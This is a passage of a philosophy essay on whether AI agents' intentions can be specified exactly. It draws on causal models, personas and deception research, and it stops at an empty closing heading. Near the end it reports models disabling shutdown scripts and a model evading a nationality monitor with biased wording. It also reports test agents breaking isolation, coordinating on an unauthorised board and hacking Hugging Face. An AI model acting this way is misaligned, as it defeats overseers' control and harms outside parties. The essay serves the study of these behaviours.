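In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object that this view makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself". They propose classifying systems by how they process information. A Class I system has no memory and responds only to its present input. A Class II system also has a memory but always uses it in the same way. A Class III system changes how it responds as a result of what it has done. They hold that only Class III systems can be agents, which excludes the thermostat.

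However, their classes seem to depend on the description too. They list the classic on/off thermostat as an example of Class I and the "bang-bang" thermostat as an example of Class II, although a bang-bang thermostat also switches the heating fully on or off. Suppose a bang-bang thermostat switches the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. At 20 degrees the heating may be on or off, depending on which way the thermostat last switched, so the thermostat has a memory if we count the position of the switch as part of its state. We can also describe the test-passing agent in two ways. Its network stays fixed while it works, so we can say it applies one unchanging rule to everything it has read so far. We can also say it changes its approach after each failed attempt.

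Something can depend on a frame of reference without being subjective. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h on a train travelling at 100 km/h is moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Her speed isn't a matter of opinion, because anyone who knows one figure and the train's speed can work out the other. Abel and colleagues give no comparable rule for converting a judgement about agency from one frame to another.

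### Finding agents in a causal model

Abel and colleagues rely partly on *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines an agent, roughly, as something that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

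The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the ground is icy, and a quarter of the time the mouse slides the opposite way. The cheese has a 90% chance of being on the right and a 10% chance of being on the left. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it goes left, with probability 0.30. Now an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slides the opposite way three-quarters of the time, and gives the mouse enough practice to notice. Going left is now the better choice, so a mouse that wants cheese will switch to going left.

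The experimenter can also find out whether the mouse wants to be on the right-hand square for its own sake. She makes the chance of getting cheese the same on every square, then changes the ice again. If the mouse no longer responds to the ice, it wanted to be on the right only to get the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn tests like these into an algorithm that labels some variables as decisions and others as goals. They prove the labels correct under certain assumptions, including that every agent acts optimally after every change. MacDermott and colleagues object that somebody first has to mark by hand which variables describe events and which describe the rules connecting them, and that the algorithm doesn't allow for degrees of agency.

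A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have designed a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. The same holds for most programs trained by reinforcement learning. The finished program doesn't adapt when its actions have new effects, but training with those effects would have produced a different program. An agent that could read that a command now does something else, and stop using it, may pass the test by itself.

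Kenton and colleagues accept that their labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. In their example, a designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer gives correct or incorrect readings.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
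| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

They say there is no contradiction here. All three models describe the same designer, and it is natural enough to say that she wanted to produce a certain kind of thermometer. But some models are more informative than others. Someone whose model leaves out correctness will conclude that the thermometer was her final goal, and will discover the mistake by adding the missing variable. Adding more variables to the richer model can't show that it was wrong about the thermometer in the same way, though it might show that she wanted correct readings only as a means to sales.

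### The test-passing agent with two variables and with one

The choice of variables can also change the result of Ward and colleagues' counterfactual test, which checks whether the agent would still have had reason to act if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway.

Suppose passing tests are worth 1 to the test-passing agent, writing a patch subtracts 0.1, and the agent doesn't care about billing. Patching is then worth 0.9 and doing nothing is worth 0. One investigator uses separate variables for whether the tests pass and whether billing is down. Another uses a single variable for whether the new release is installed, and treats installation as one state of the whole system, in which the tests pass and no invoices go out.

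| Model | What is guaranteed without a patch | Value of patching | Value of doing nothing | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two variables | Tests pass | 0.9 | 1 | Yes |
| Two variables | Billing is down | 0.9 | 0 | No |
| One variable | New release installed | 0.9 | 1 | Yes |

With two variables, the agent intends the tests to pass but doesn't intend the outage. With one variable, it intends the whole new state, including the outage, because the model can't separate them. The two investigators get these different answers even though they used the same definition, costs and facts about what happened that night.

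The second investigator's result gets stranger if the agent dislikes outages. Suppose an outage lowers the agent's utility by 0.3, so that patching is worth 0.6. With two variables, guaranteeing the outage makes doing nothing worth −0.3, so the agent still doesn't intend the outage. With one variable, guaranteeing the new state makes doing nothing worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, which is better than patching. The agent therefore counts as intending the whole state, including the outage, even though it would prefer to avoid the outage.

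A defender of exact intentions can reply that the agent's own variables are the right ones. Ward and colleagues usually treat the causal model as representing what the agent believes. This seems reasonable for a person like Oedipus, who had separate ideas of the man at the crossroads and of his father. For the test-passing agent, somebody would have to find out whether its network represents the tests and billing separately, and it may do so on one occasion but not on another. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also attach a utility to each complete assignment of values to the model's variables, so if the modeller leaves billing out, the calculation can't include the agent's feelings about billing.

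### Groups and their members

Levels can also differ in how many agents they contain. Suppose three engineers decide together whether to install the date patch. They agree that the team should install it only if it repairs the fault and nothing else relies on the old date format.

| | It repairs the fault | Nothing relies on the old format | Install it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
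| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each engineer is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for installing the patch and a majority rejects the conclusion. This is the discursive dilemma, which the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have studied. If the team votes on the reasons, it will install a patch that two of its three members oppose, whereas if it votes on the conclusion, it will reject the patch despite accepting both reasons it agreed would justify installing it.

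With three reasons instead of two, the team could install something that every member opposes. If each engineer rejects a different reason, each reason passes by two votes to one, although nobody accepts all three. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that changing the voting rule does not remove the general problem. For questions connected in this way, no rule that treats all members alike and all questions alike can turn every possible combination of consistent individual opinions into a complete and consistent set of group opinions.

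They concluded that a group can be an agent with attitudes of its own. Those attitudes depend on what the members think and on how the group makes decisions, so we can't find out whether the team intends to install the patch just by asking each member whether to install it. The team and its members are different agents, so their intentions can differ without contradiction. A record of everyone's personal intentions, however exact, could therefore leave out the team's.

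Artificial systems can have the same structure. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common reinforcement learning design with two parts, a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring and an actor that chooses the action with the highest prediction. In a detailed model these are two agents. The critic's goal is accurate prediction and the actor's is a high score from the critic, so neither has reward as its goal. In a coarser model the whole system is one agent whose goal is reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both models as accurate. They reject a third model, even though it also fits how the parts are connected. It includes the critic's decision but doesn't treat the actor as an agent, which wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence the reward.

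Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, argue that several language models working with tools, with people and with each other may together have a kind of agency that no single model has. Theirs is a position paper, and it proposes ways in which this might happen without demonstrating it. But it raises a practical question about the test-passing agent, which might consist of one model that writes patches and another that approves them. The outage could then result from a policy that neither model has. (Personas and conversation threads raise similar questions about a single language model.)

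The biologist Michael Levin extends this reasoning to cells and tissues. When he and his colleagues scrambled the faces of tadpoles, the eyes, jaws and other organs moved along unusual paths, and most of the animals still developed into frogs with largely normal faces. In flatworms, briefly disturbing the electrical signalling between cells can produce a worm with two heads. If someone later cuts off both heads in plain water, the worm can grow two heads again, although its genes haven't changed. No individual cell has a goal about the number of heads, but Levin infers that the tissue's goal is a target shape, stored partly in electrical patterns, that experimenters can rewrite.

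Critics object that gene regulation and chemical and electrical signalling explain these results without any goals. The philosopher Fred Adams has argued that bacteria and plants process information without having the contentful states that cognition requires. Levin's experiments show that describing a tissue by its target is useful, because it led to interventions that worked. But a thermostat also reaches 20 degrees from many starting temperatures, and we can change its target by turning a dial. The experiments therefore support attributing to tissues the kind of goal that thermostats have. Levin would probably accept this, since he places thermostats, tissues and people on a single scale. Showing that a tissue intends anything in the sense that a developer does would require further evidence, such as evidence that it commits to a plan.

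### Why the choice of level need not be arbitrary

List argues that levels of description are more than a convenience. He thinks we should believe in whatever our best explanations refer to, at whichever level those explanations work. We can't explain why the developer opened her laptop from the positions of her atoms, or at least we couldn't identify the pattern that would still hold if her atoms were arranged differently. If we need intentions to explain what people do, then intentions are real, even though they don't appear in physics.

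The same standard can favour one set of variables over another. The agent that dislikes outages could also make the tests pass by writing a second date function for them and leaving the old one to billing. With a penalty of 0.2, this option is worth 0.8 to the agent, compared with 0.6 for the original patch, so it should switch. An agent that doesn't care about billing should keep to the original patch, which is worth 0.9 to it. The investigator with two variables can predict this difference, but the investigator with one variable can't describe the new option, in which the tests pass and billing keeps running.

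Comparing predictions across levels takes some care because the highest possible score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness rises with the number of choices in the model. The maximum is 0.69 for a single choice between repairing code and editing a test, but 6.9 if we describe the same work as ten two-option choices. Picking the level with the highest score would therefore tend to favour the description that divides the agent's work into the smallest pieces. Dividing each score by its maximum would correct for this, though we would still have to decide which possible goals to consider.

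Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, provide something closer to the rule that relates the passenger's two speeds. They ask when a coarse causal model is a faithful summary of a detailed one, and one of their examples is whether a model of someone's beliefs, desires and intentions faithfully summarises a model of her neurons. The basic requirement is that two routes lead to the same place. We can make a change in the detailed model, see what happens and then summarise the result, or we can summarise the change first and make it in the coarse model:

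summary(result of the detailed change) = result of summary(the detailed change)

Suppose 99 people vote on a proposal after a campaign that can run either or both of two advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and people in the same group are equally likely to be swayed by each advertisement. A detailed model records each person's vote, while a coarse model records only the number of votes for the proposal in each group and whether it passed. Running an advertisement has the same effect in both models, so a claim about advertisements carries over from one to the other. But changing one particular person's vote has no counterpart in the coarse model, because her vote doesn't determine her group's total.

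A summary can also fail by merging states that have different effects. If the coarse model includes only the total of three variables, every combination of values with the same total must lead to the same outcomes.

This requirement undermines the claim that the test-passing agent intended the outage. The detailed model has four states, since the tests can pass or fail and billing can be up or down. The coarse model has to classify each of them as "new release installed" or "not installed". The state in which the tests pass and billing is up is difficult to classify.

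1. If this state counts as "installed", then being installed doesn't imply an outage, and an agent that intends the release to be installed doesn't thereby intend the outage.
2. If it counts as "not installed", then "not installed" covers a state worth 1 to the agent and another worth 0. The coarse model can't say what doing nothing is worth, so we can't apply the counterfactual test.

The second investigator could rescue the coarse model by forbidding any change that affects the tests without affecting billing. *Abstracting Causal Models* allows such restrictions, and *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) explains that they are meant to keep only the interventions with a counterpart at the higher level. But then she can't distinguish an aim from a side effect, because that requires asking what the agent would have done if the tests had been going to pass anyway with billing intact.

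So the two investigators' verdicts are not equally well supported. This result depends on having a detailed model that includes everything relevant, and Beckers and Halpern accept that what counts as an inessential difference is "to some extent in the eye of the beholder". Their method also compares a coarse description with a finer one of the same thing, so we can't use it to decide whether to describe the network alone or together with the process that trained it.

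### Exactness at a single level

Someone who believes intentions can be specified exactly could drop the claim that the answer is the same at every level of description, and claim only that each level has one definite and complete answer to what an agent intends.

The claim can't be true of every level. A description of the computer's transistors could in principle cover everything the test-passing agent does, but it has no variables for tests or billing, so it can't be used to specify an intention about either. Anyone defending the claim has to restrict it to levels whose variables can express an intention.

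Even there, much of the exactness may come from the observer. Suppose the developer intends to get a small patch but has no limit in mind. An investigator who records the number of changed lines still needs a cutoff to say which patches fit the intention. If she records only whether a patch has fewer than 80 changed lines, every patch will either fit or not, but only because she has replaced the developer's vague intention with a sharper one.

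Omitting variables also makes completeness easy to achieve. A model without billing settles whether the agent intended each outcome it can describe by leaving out the outcome everyone wants to know about. A company could truthfully report that its agent intended nothing harmful in any respect the company had recorded. People therefore need to agree on the variables before they look at the results, or at least include whatever turned out to matter.

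A formal definition still gives exact answers once its inputs, including the variables, are fixed. This claim is far weaker than the exact-intention assumption, but it is not trivial, because an investigator can check whether the verdict changes when she adds detail. The verdict "the agent intended the outage" changes when she separates billing from the tests. The verdict "the agent intended the tests to pass" stays the same, but it might change if she also separates correct dates from a favourable report by the test runner, since the agent may have intended only the report.

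## Attributing intentions to present AI systems

To find out whether the test-passing agent intended to write sound code or only to get a favourable report, an investigator first needs to specify what "the agent" refers to. The agent runs on a large language model, a network trained to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The same network serves thousands of other customers from computers in several cities, and the character it writes in depends on the conversation. "The agent" could therefore mean the trained network, the network as it worked on this job, the conversation with the developer, or the helpful assistant that the network was playing.

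### Which thing would have the intention

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers offers a way to ask who has an intention without first settling whether there is one. He treats the things we talk to as "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his definition, which says that a system has a quasi-belief if a suitable interpretation of its behaviour would credit it with that belief. People who accept Dennett's intentional stance think real belief is roughly this. Chalmers only defines a new word, so people can agree that the agent quasi-believes the tests pass while disagreeing about whether it believes anything.

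Chalmers accepts that even simple systems can have quasi-states. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map, for example, quasi-desires to cross the flat. Congdon complains that this weakens any claim about language models, and that somebody will eventually have to find out whether they have real mental states. That is fair, but the question of who has the intention arises either way. As Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?*, even someone who treats a model's mental states as a useful fiction has to say which thing the fiction is about.

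Chalmers sets five conditions for identifying what we are talking to when we talk to a language model. The candidate should process what we type and produce the replies, last through the conversation, have coherent apparent beliefs and desires, really have the beliefs and desires it appears to have, and be a single system. He thinks the trained model meets these conditions poorly, because it is an abstract function that need not be running anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently in different conversations. A piece of hardware does no better, because a machine in New York may produce one reply and a machine in Texas the next, and each machine handles many people's conversations at once.

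A better candidate is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, whichever machines it runs on. But a company may switch a conversation from a fast model to a slower one that reasons at length, and Chalmers doesn't think the user is then talking to someone new. He settles on the thread, a series of instances in which each continues from the conversation record left by the one before.

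Jonathan Birch thinks the companion that seems to persist through a conversation with an AI system is an illusion, because each step is a separate event joined to the next only by the transcript. If he is right, the agent that passes the test could not have formed an intention when it read the instruction and then carried out that intention ten minutes later.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than the transcript carries over from one prediction to the next. As a model reads, it stores lists of numbers for every token, and parts of the network called attention heads draw on them for each new prediction. In Llama 3 70B, which is far smaller than the leading models, predicting the 101st token uses 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier tokens. Some of what these links carry resembles an intention, in that it comes before an action, guides it and brings about what it represents. When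 researchers asked the model Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before the new line had begun, then stayed active and steered the wording until the line ended with "rabbit".

If another model takes over after the words "His hunger", it gets the words but not the first model's stored numbers, and it may end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin infer that a second mind has replaced the first, which counts against threads. Moving to another server disrupts much less, because the same model rereads the transcript and rebuilds nearly the same internal states.

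A rhyme is a favourable example for them, though, because its plan appears nowhere in the text. Coding agents often write down their plans. If the test-passing agent had written "rewrite the date function, then run all eleven tests", a new model could read the note and carry on. How much of an intention survives a change of model then depends on how much of it the first model wrote down.

### Characters and personas

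The thread and the virtual instance share the problem that one conversation can contain very different behaviour. Congdon points out that a model's quasi-beliefs reverse immediately if a user steers it into acting as a villain. He concludes that these quasi-beliefs are predictions about the context rather than psychological states.

Another response is that the beliefs belong to a character the model simulates. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters from its initial training text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, people who use an AI assistant are dealing with something roughly like a character in a story that the model is writing, and it was the Assistant that meant to get the tests to pass.

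Some evidence suggests that characters correspond to something inside the network. Researchers found that models trained on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Several teams traced these answers to persona vectors, which are directions in the network's internal activity associated with traits such as malice or flattery. Adding activity along the malicious direction produced such answers, and subtracting it suppressed them.

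Lu and colleagues, whose work Beckmann and Butlin describe, had three models play 275 roles and recorded the models' activity in each. In one model, four of about 4,000 directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles, though in another it took 19. The main direction ran from roles like teacher and librarian to roles like ghost and demon. When a user kept pressing a model about its experience, its activity drifted away from the teacher end and it began to claim that it was conscious. It stopped making the claim when the researchers held its activity near the teacher end.

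Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which this drift had already happened and altered the stored numbers for the model's own earlier replies by about 15%. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The unaltered model called itself a ghost in the machine every time, and the altered one called itself a language model every time. They call the result preliminary, and it comes from one model and one conversation, but it suggests that a character persists partly because the network uses a record of having played it.

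The finding closest to intention comes from *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann et al., 2026). Beckmann and Butlin report that the paper identifies a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how much the model likes a task. When the model plays its usual assistant, activity along this direction is high for creative writing and low for composing a phishing email. When it plays a malicious persona, activity is high for phishing. Measuring only this direction would therefore show what the current persona prefers, but not what the model prefers regardless of persona.

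Beckmann and Butlin therefore add two candidates. An instance-persona is the stretch of one conversation in which a single persona is active. A model-persona is the machinery in a model that runs whenever that persona is active, in any conversation. Whether an intention still has the same owner can depend on which candidate is used.

| Candidate | After a switch to another model | After a change of persona | In a second conversation with the same model and persona |
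|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Different | Same | Same |
| Virtual instance | Different | Same | Different |
| Thread | Same | Same | Different |
| Instance-persona | Different | Different | Different |
| Model-persona | Different | Different | Same |

One objection to the persona views is that a change of persona resembles what happened to Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his brain. Hardly anybody thinks a new person replaced him, although his friends said he was no longer Gage. The new persona also has access to everything the network stored under the old one, so on the instance-persona view a new mind begins with somebody else's memories and plans. Beckmann and Butlin accept this as a drawback and leave the choice of view open.

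They also distinguish personas from roles. An assistant that plays Voldemort on request still refuses harmful requests, while a model that has been pushed deep into the part does not. An agent's claim that it was only playing a part is therefore weak evidence about its intentions, since the part may be superficial or may have taken over the mechanisms that set its preferences.

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, locate characters outside the network. They think a character emerges between the user and one or more models as they predict each other, much as a pattern can move across a screen without belonging to any pixel. They argue that a character can have beliefs, desires and intentions by Dennett's test of a real pattern, as long as no simpler account predicts the conversation equally well. On this view, changing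 the model need not affect the character.

Keeling and Street's own comparison shows how demanding the test is. Two friends play Dungeons & Dragons as a ruthless queen and a servile bard. We can predict much of the game from what the queen wants, but Keeling and Street deny that she has a mind, because positing minds only for the two players explains the game more simply and more robustly than positing minds for the characters too. They argue that in conversations with language models, by contrast, the character is indispensable. Whether it is depends on how well we can predict a conversation from the model's own dispositions. If Marks and colleagues are right that training concentrates on one Assistant, a short description of the model and its default character might predict most of what it does, and positing a separate mind in each conversation would add little to the explanation.

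Lawyers also need to count agents, and *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes telling one AI agent from another by continuity in the pursuit of goals. This makes sense for liability, which depends on whether something responds to incentives. But it can't help an investigator who doesn't yet know the goals. If she defines the agent as whatever was trying to pass tests, her finding that the agent was trying to pass tests just follows from her definition.

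### Whether language models can intend to say anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that language models have the intentions that meaning requires. When someone says that a bat is stuck in the window, whether she means the animal or the sports equipment depends on what she intends. They argue that all language depends on intentions in this way, because any string of marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages. The intention can be implicit rather than conscious, and a speaker has an implicit intention when a thought with the right content explains what she says.

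They give several reasons why a language model lacks even these. Software first cuts the text into tokens, often at points that carry no meaning, and gives "bat" the same code whichever kind of bat the writer had in mind. Training then rewards the model only for predicting tokens, so if the model has any implicit intention, it is to predict the next token. A network of the same design can also process proteins or brain scans, so nothing in the network marks its numbers as standing for words. They illustrate this with an imagined community whose language has the grammar of English but very different meanings. A model trained on that community's texts would plausibly end up with exactly the same weights as one trained on English.

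On their view, readers supply the meaning themselves, as they would if an ant's trail in the sand happened to look like a sentence. They call this ersatz meaning and accept that people can learn a great deal from it.

The point about tokens is the weakest, because it concerns only the first step of processing. Beckmann and Butlin describe how later layers combine each token with its context, so that "Michael" followed by "Jordan" activates a feature linked to basketball. The same process can distinguish a bat in a cave from a bat in a locker room. The imagined community raises a harder problem, much like Kripke's, because it suggests that nothing inside the network determines what its states are about. This problem has less force for a coding agent, because its outputs run as commands, and a command to delete a file deletes it however anyone interprets the words.

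Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, their conclusion covers only communicative intentions. An agent could mean nothing by its report and still have been trying to get the tests to pass. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) argues that we should not dismiss such practical intentions. It cites "function vectors", internal states that researchers can use to start or interrupt a task across a wide range of inputs. This suggests that the states guide what a model does. As with the rabbit, this is evidence of something that plays part of an intention's role over a few words or a short task. It falls well short of showing a commitment that lasts through a day's work and resists reconsideration.

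### Predicting sixteen answers from one belief

One can ask whether mental states help predict a model's behavior without settling whether they are real. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked this about beliefs. They chose three kinds of problem: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each kind, they took 500 cases and asked a range of models 16 questions about each case.

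Some questions were about how likely something was. Others required a decision and stated the stakes in different ways. For example, a model might be told that it should act if the probability is above a third, that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or that it can bet at two to one. Someone who thinks the probability is 40% and maximises expected value should act in all three.

Smolin and Wilder then used some of the model's answers to infer one number per case, its supposed degree of belief, and used that number to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put between 80% and 95% of comparisons in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. They also accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions stayed accurate for types of question and problem that had not been used to fit the method. Less capable models were much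 less predictable. Using two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

This is good evidence that a single belief summarises how a capable model handles such problems. It reveals little about goals, because the experimenters supplied the stakes. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason for a while, then split the conversation into branches and measured the belief separately in each. Beliefs changed meaningfully during the reasoning, so a running instance can hold a different belief from the model it started from.

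### Why deception is hard to label

Outside such experiments, nobody sets the stakes, and an observer has to infer beliefs and goals together. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* why this hinders research on detecting deception. To test a detector, researchers need examples they know to be deceptive and examples they know to be honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have enough such examples.

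They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve something. Suppose the test-passing agent reports that its patch affects nothing else. The transcript would be the same in three different cases. The agent may believe the report, in which case it has made an honest mistake. It may know that the patch affects billing but write the sentence because reports on patches usually end that way. Or it may know this and be trying to make the developer believe the report, which is the only one of the three cases that counts as strategic deception.

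Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape and can't stop doing so. An opossum reacts to feeling threatened by playing dead. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden, could be reacting or bluffing. Its owner can test this by looking sceptical. If the dog keeps whining, it has probably just learned that whining gets the door opened.

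A published case about loan applications is similarly hard to classify. Researchers trained a model to summarise applications for another copy of itself, which made the decision. The training data rewarded favouring some nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have been concealing its reasons, or it might have acquired a reflex for writing unkindly about those applicants. Smith and colleagues would guess that it was a reflex, since the training was so narrow, but say that telling the two apart would take further investigation.

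Two more problems affect the most common experiments. Researchers often get a model to deceive by placing it in a fictional scenario, where it may be following an instruction to play a liar without aiming to mislead anyone. A prompt can also change what a model believes. If a prompt says the company retired its billing service last year, the model may be sincere when it reports that nothing uses the old date format, even though it would give a different answer in other contexts.

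Researchers can learn more about an agent's intentions by varying the situation, as the dog's owner does. They could tell the test-passing agent that the developer will check every dependent service herself. If it then mentions billing, its earlier silence probably depended on what it expected her to find out. Smith and colleagues also think a model's written reasoning is a sound basis for labels at present, though it may not remain one. Measuring plain falsehood instead of deception avoids the question about goals but still requires knowing what the model believes.

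### Working through a shutdown notice

In 2025, there was a dispute about which goal explained how some AI models behaved when faced with shutdown, though nobody contested the behaviour itself. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported the behaviour in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave models a series of simple maths problems and, partway through, notified each model that the computer would shut down if the model asked for the next problem. Some models disabled the shutdown script and went on working. In an early version of the experiment, OpenAI's o3 did this in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions included a request to allow the shutdown, it still did so in 7 of 100.

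Many people took this as a sign of self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, looked for a more mundane explanation. They read the reasoning that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in the same setting and found that it treated the shutdown as an obstacle to what it took to be its main job, finishing the problems. They then rewrote the instructions to say that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, and the resistance disappeared in Gemini, o3 and o4-mini. They also asked models to shut themselves down after the work was done, and the models complied.

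That last test resembles the counterfactual test of Ward and colleagues, where the guaranteed outcome is that the problems are finished. If a model wanted above all to keep running, it should have resisted whether or not the problems were finished. It didn't, which counts strongly against self-preservation as the main motive in this setting. A weak preference for staying on could still have led it to resist when the instructions were unclear. The Palisade team also found that resistance varied with how strongly the prompt suggested self-preservation and how clearly it asked for compliance. In some versions, models sabotaged the shutdown up to 97% of the time.

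The two readings disagree about the model's end, but under both it disabled the script intentionally. Even if it did so just to finish the problems, disabling the script was a means to that end, and people intend their means.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares the wider research on "scheming", where models supposedly pursue hidden goals, to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. One chimpanzee, Nim, seemed to be forming sentences until his trainer, Herbert Terrace, studied the videotapes and saw how often Nim's signs followed his teachers' own. The paper argues that the ape researchers attributed human traits too freely, relied on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing, and that work on scheming has the same faults.

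The shutdown experiments avoid the second fault because they report rates over many runs. The first version of the experiments was open to the third, because the researchers did not say in advance how a model that cared about its task rather than itself would behave differently. Rajamanoharan and Nanda supplied that comparison. Smith and colleagues cite this work as the kind of investigation needed to distinguish a simple trigger from a complex motive.

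### Errors that pursue nothing

All these readings assume that a harmful action served some goal. Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask how much of what goes wrong is better described as a mess. They run a model on the same task many times and divide its errors into bias, the part that is the same every time, and variance, the part that changes from run to run:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

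Suppose the developer asks three agents to delete a server's log files once they are 90 days old, and each agent does the job many times.

| Cutoffs the agent uses | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days every time | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 days in half the runs, 90 in the rest | 225 | 225 | 0.5 |
| 60 days in half the runs, 120 in the rest | 0 | 900 | 1 |

The first agent behaves as if it wanted to clear out more files than she asked for. The third agent's errors are just as large on average, but they show no consistent tendency that needs explaining.

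Hägele and colleagues found that in every task and leading model they measured, failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. Larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones in several but not all settings. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

This usefully corrects the habit of looking for a motive behind every failure, but a low score does not show that a system has a goal. The first agent may miscount days in the same way every time. A high score doesn't show that a system lacks goals either, because it compares separate runs. If the trained model is what has intentions, the third agent has no definite intention about the cutoff. If each thread has its own, half of them may have aimed steadily at 60 days and half at 120. We could find out by stopping a run halfway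 and continuing it several times from that point, as Smolin and Wilder did with beliefs. If the continuations agree, the thread had settled on a cutoff even though the model had not.

### A motive for hundreds of agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation the following month. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly motivated by a wish to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

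METR based its account on what the agents did, the reasoning they wrote and how they worked together. This is richer evidence than most investigators of human crowds get, and for the reasons Smith and colleagues give, written reasoning deserves some weight. But 700 agents giving the same reason don't provide 700 independent pieces of evidence, because once one agent had posted an explanation on the board, others could read it and repeat it in their own reasoning. Finding out how many arrived at the motive separately would require checking what each agent wrote before it first read the board.

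The motive might also belong to the group but not to most of its members. Suppose 50 agents wanted to understand the scoring and 650 joined because a message asked for help. The attack could then be an attempt to understand the scoring, because the leaders wanted this and the division of labour served that aim, even though a typical attacker did not want it. About 500 other agents in the same test did not take part at all. A statement about what "the agents" wanted omits all of these differences, so METR's "seemed" and "mainly" are appropriate.

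METR's conclusion could mean any of three things, and each needs different support. The first is a prediction that similar agents in a similar test will target the scoring program. One recorded incident gives some reason to expect this, and anyone with the agents and a safe copy of the test could check it without deciding what a motive is. Smolin and Wilder's results support predictive claims about beliefs in the settings they tried.

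As an explanation, it implies that the agents attacked because they wanted to understand the scoring, so most of them would have held back if someone had explained the scoring at the start. Logs can provide evidence for this but can't establish it, because they record only what happened. An experimenter would have to rerun the test with the scoring explained, and again with the answers freely available. Rajamanoharan and Nanda did something comparable for the shutdown notice, so their explanation is better supported than one based on transcripts alone.

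If the claim that the agents intended to understand the scoring is about inner states, it means that each agent had an internal state that represented understanding the scoring as something to bring about, and that this state drove what the agent did. To support that, researchers would have to find the state, alter it and see the agent's aim change, as they have done on a small scale for personas. They would also have to say whether the state belonged to the model, to one agent's thread or to a persona that hundreds of threads shared.

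## Whether an exact intention would rule out unintended consequences

Suppose that the developer's intention is exact and settles every possible outcome, that it requires billing to keep running, and that the test-passing agent shares it fully. A result is unintended if it conflicts with this shared intention. The agent could still take down billing that night if neither it nor the developer knows that billing uses the date function.

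If the agent suspects that something relies on the old date format, it can leave the old function alone and write a second one for the tests. This works whether or not billing uses the old function. But sometimes no single action works in every possible case. Suppose the agent must also send tonight's invoices to a bank that may or may not have switched to the new format. The right format is whichever one the bank now uses, but the agent can't ask which that is.

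To rule out unintended consequences, the agent needs an action that is right in every case it can't exclude:

there is an action a such that, for every possible state of the world w, the result of a in w fits the intention

Making the intention more exact doesn't reduce the number of possible states. It may even leave the agent with fewer safe actions, because a more complete intention rules out results that a less complete one would leave open.

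### Why consequences surprise people

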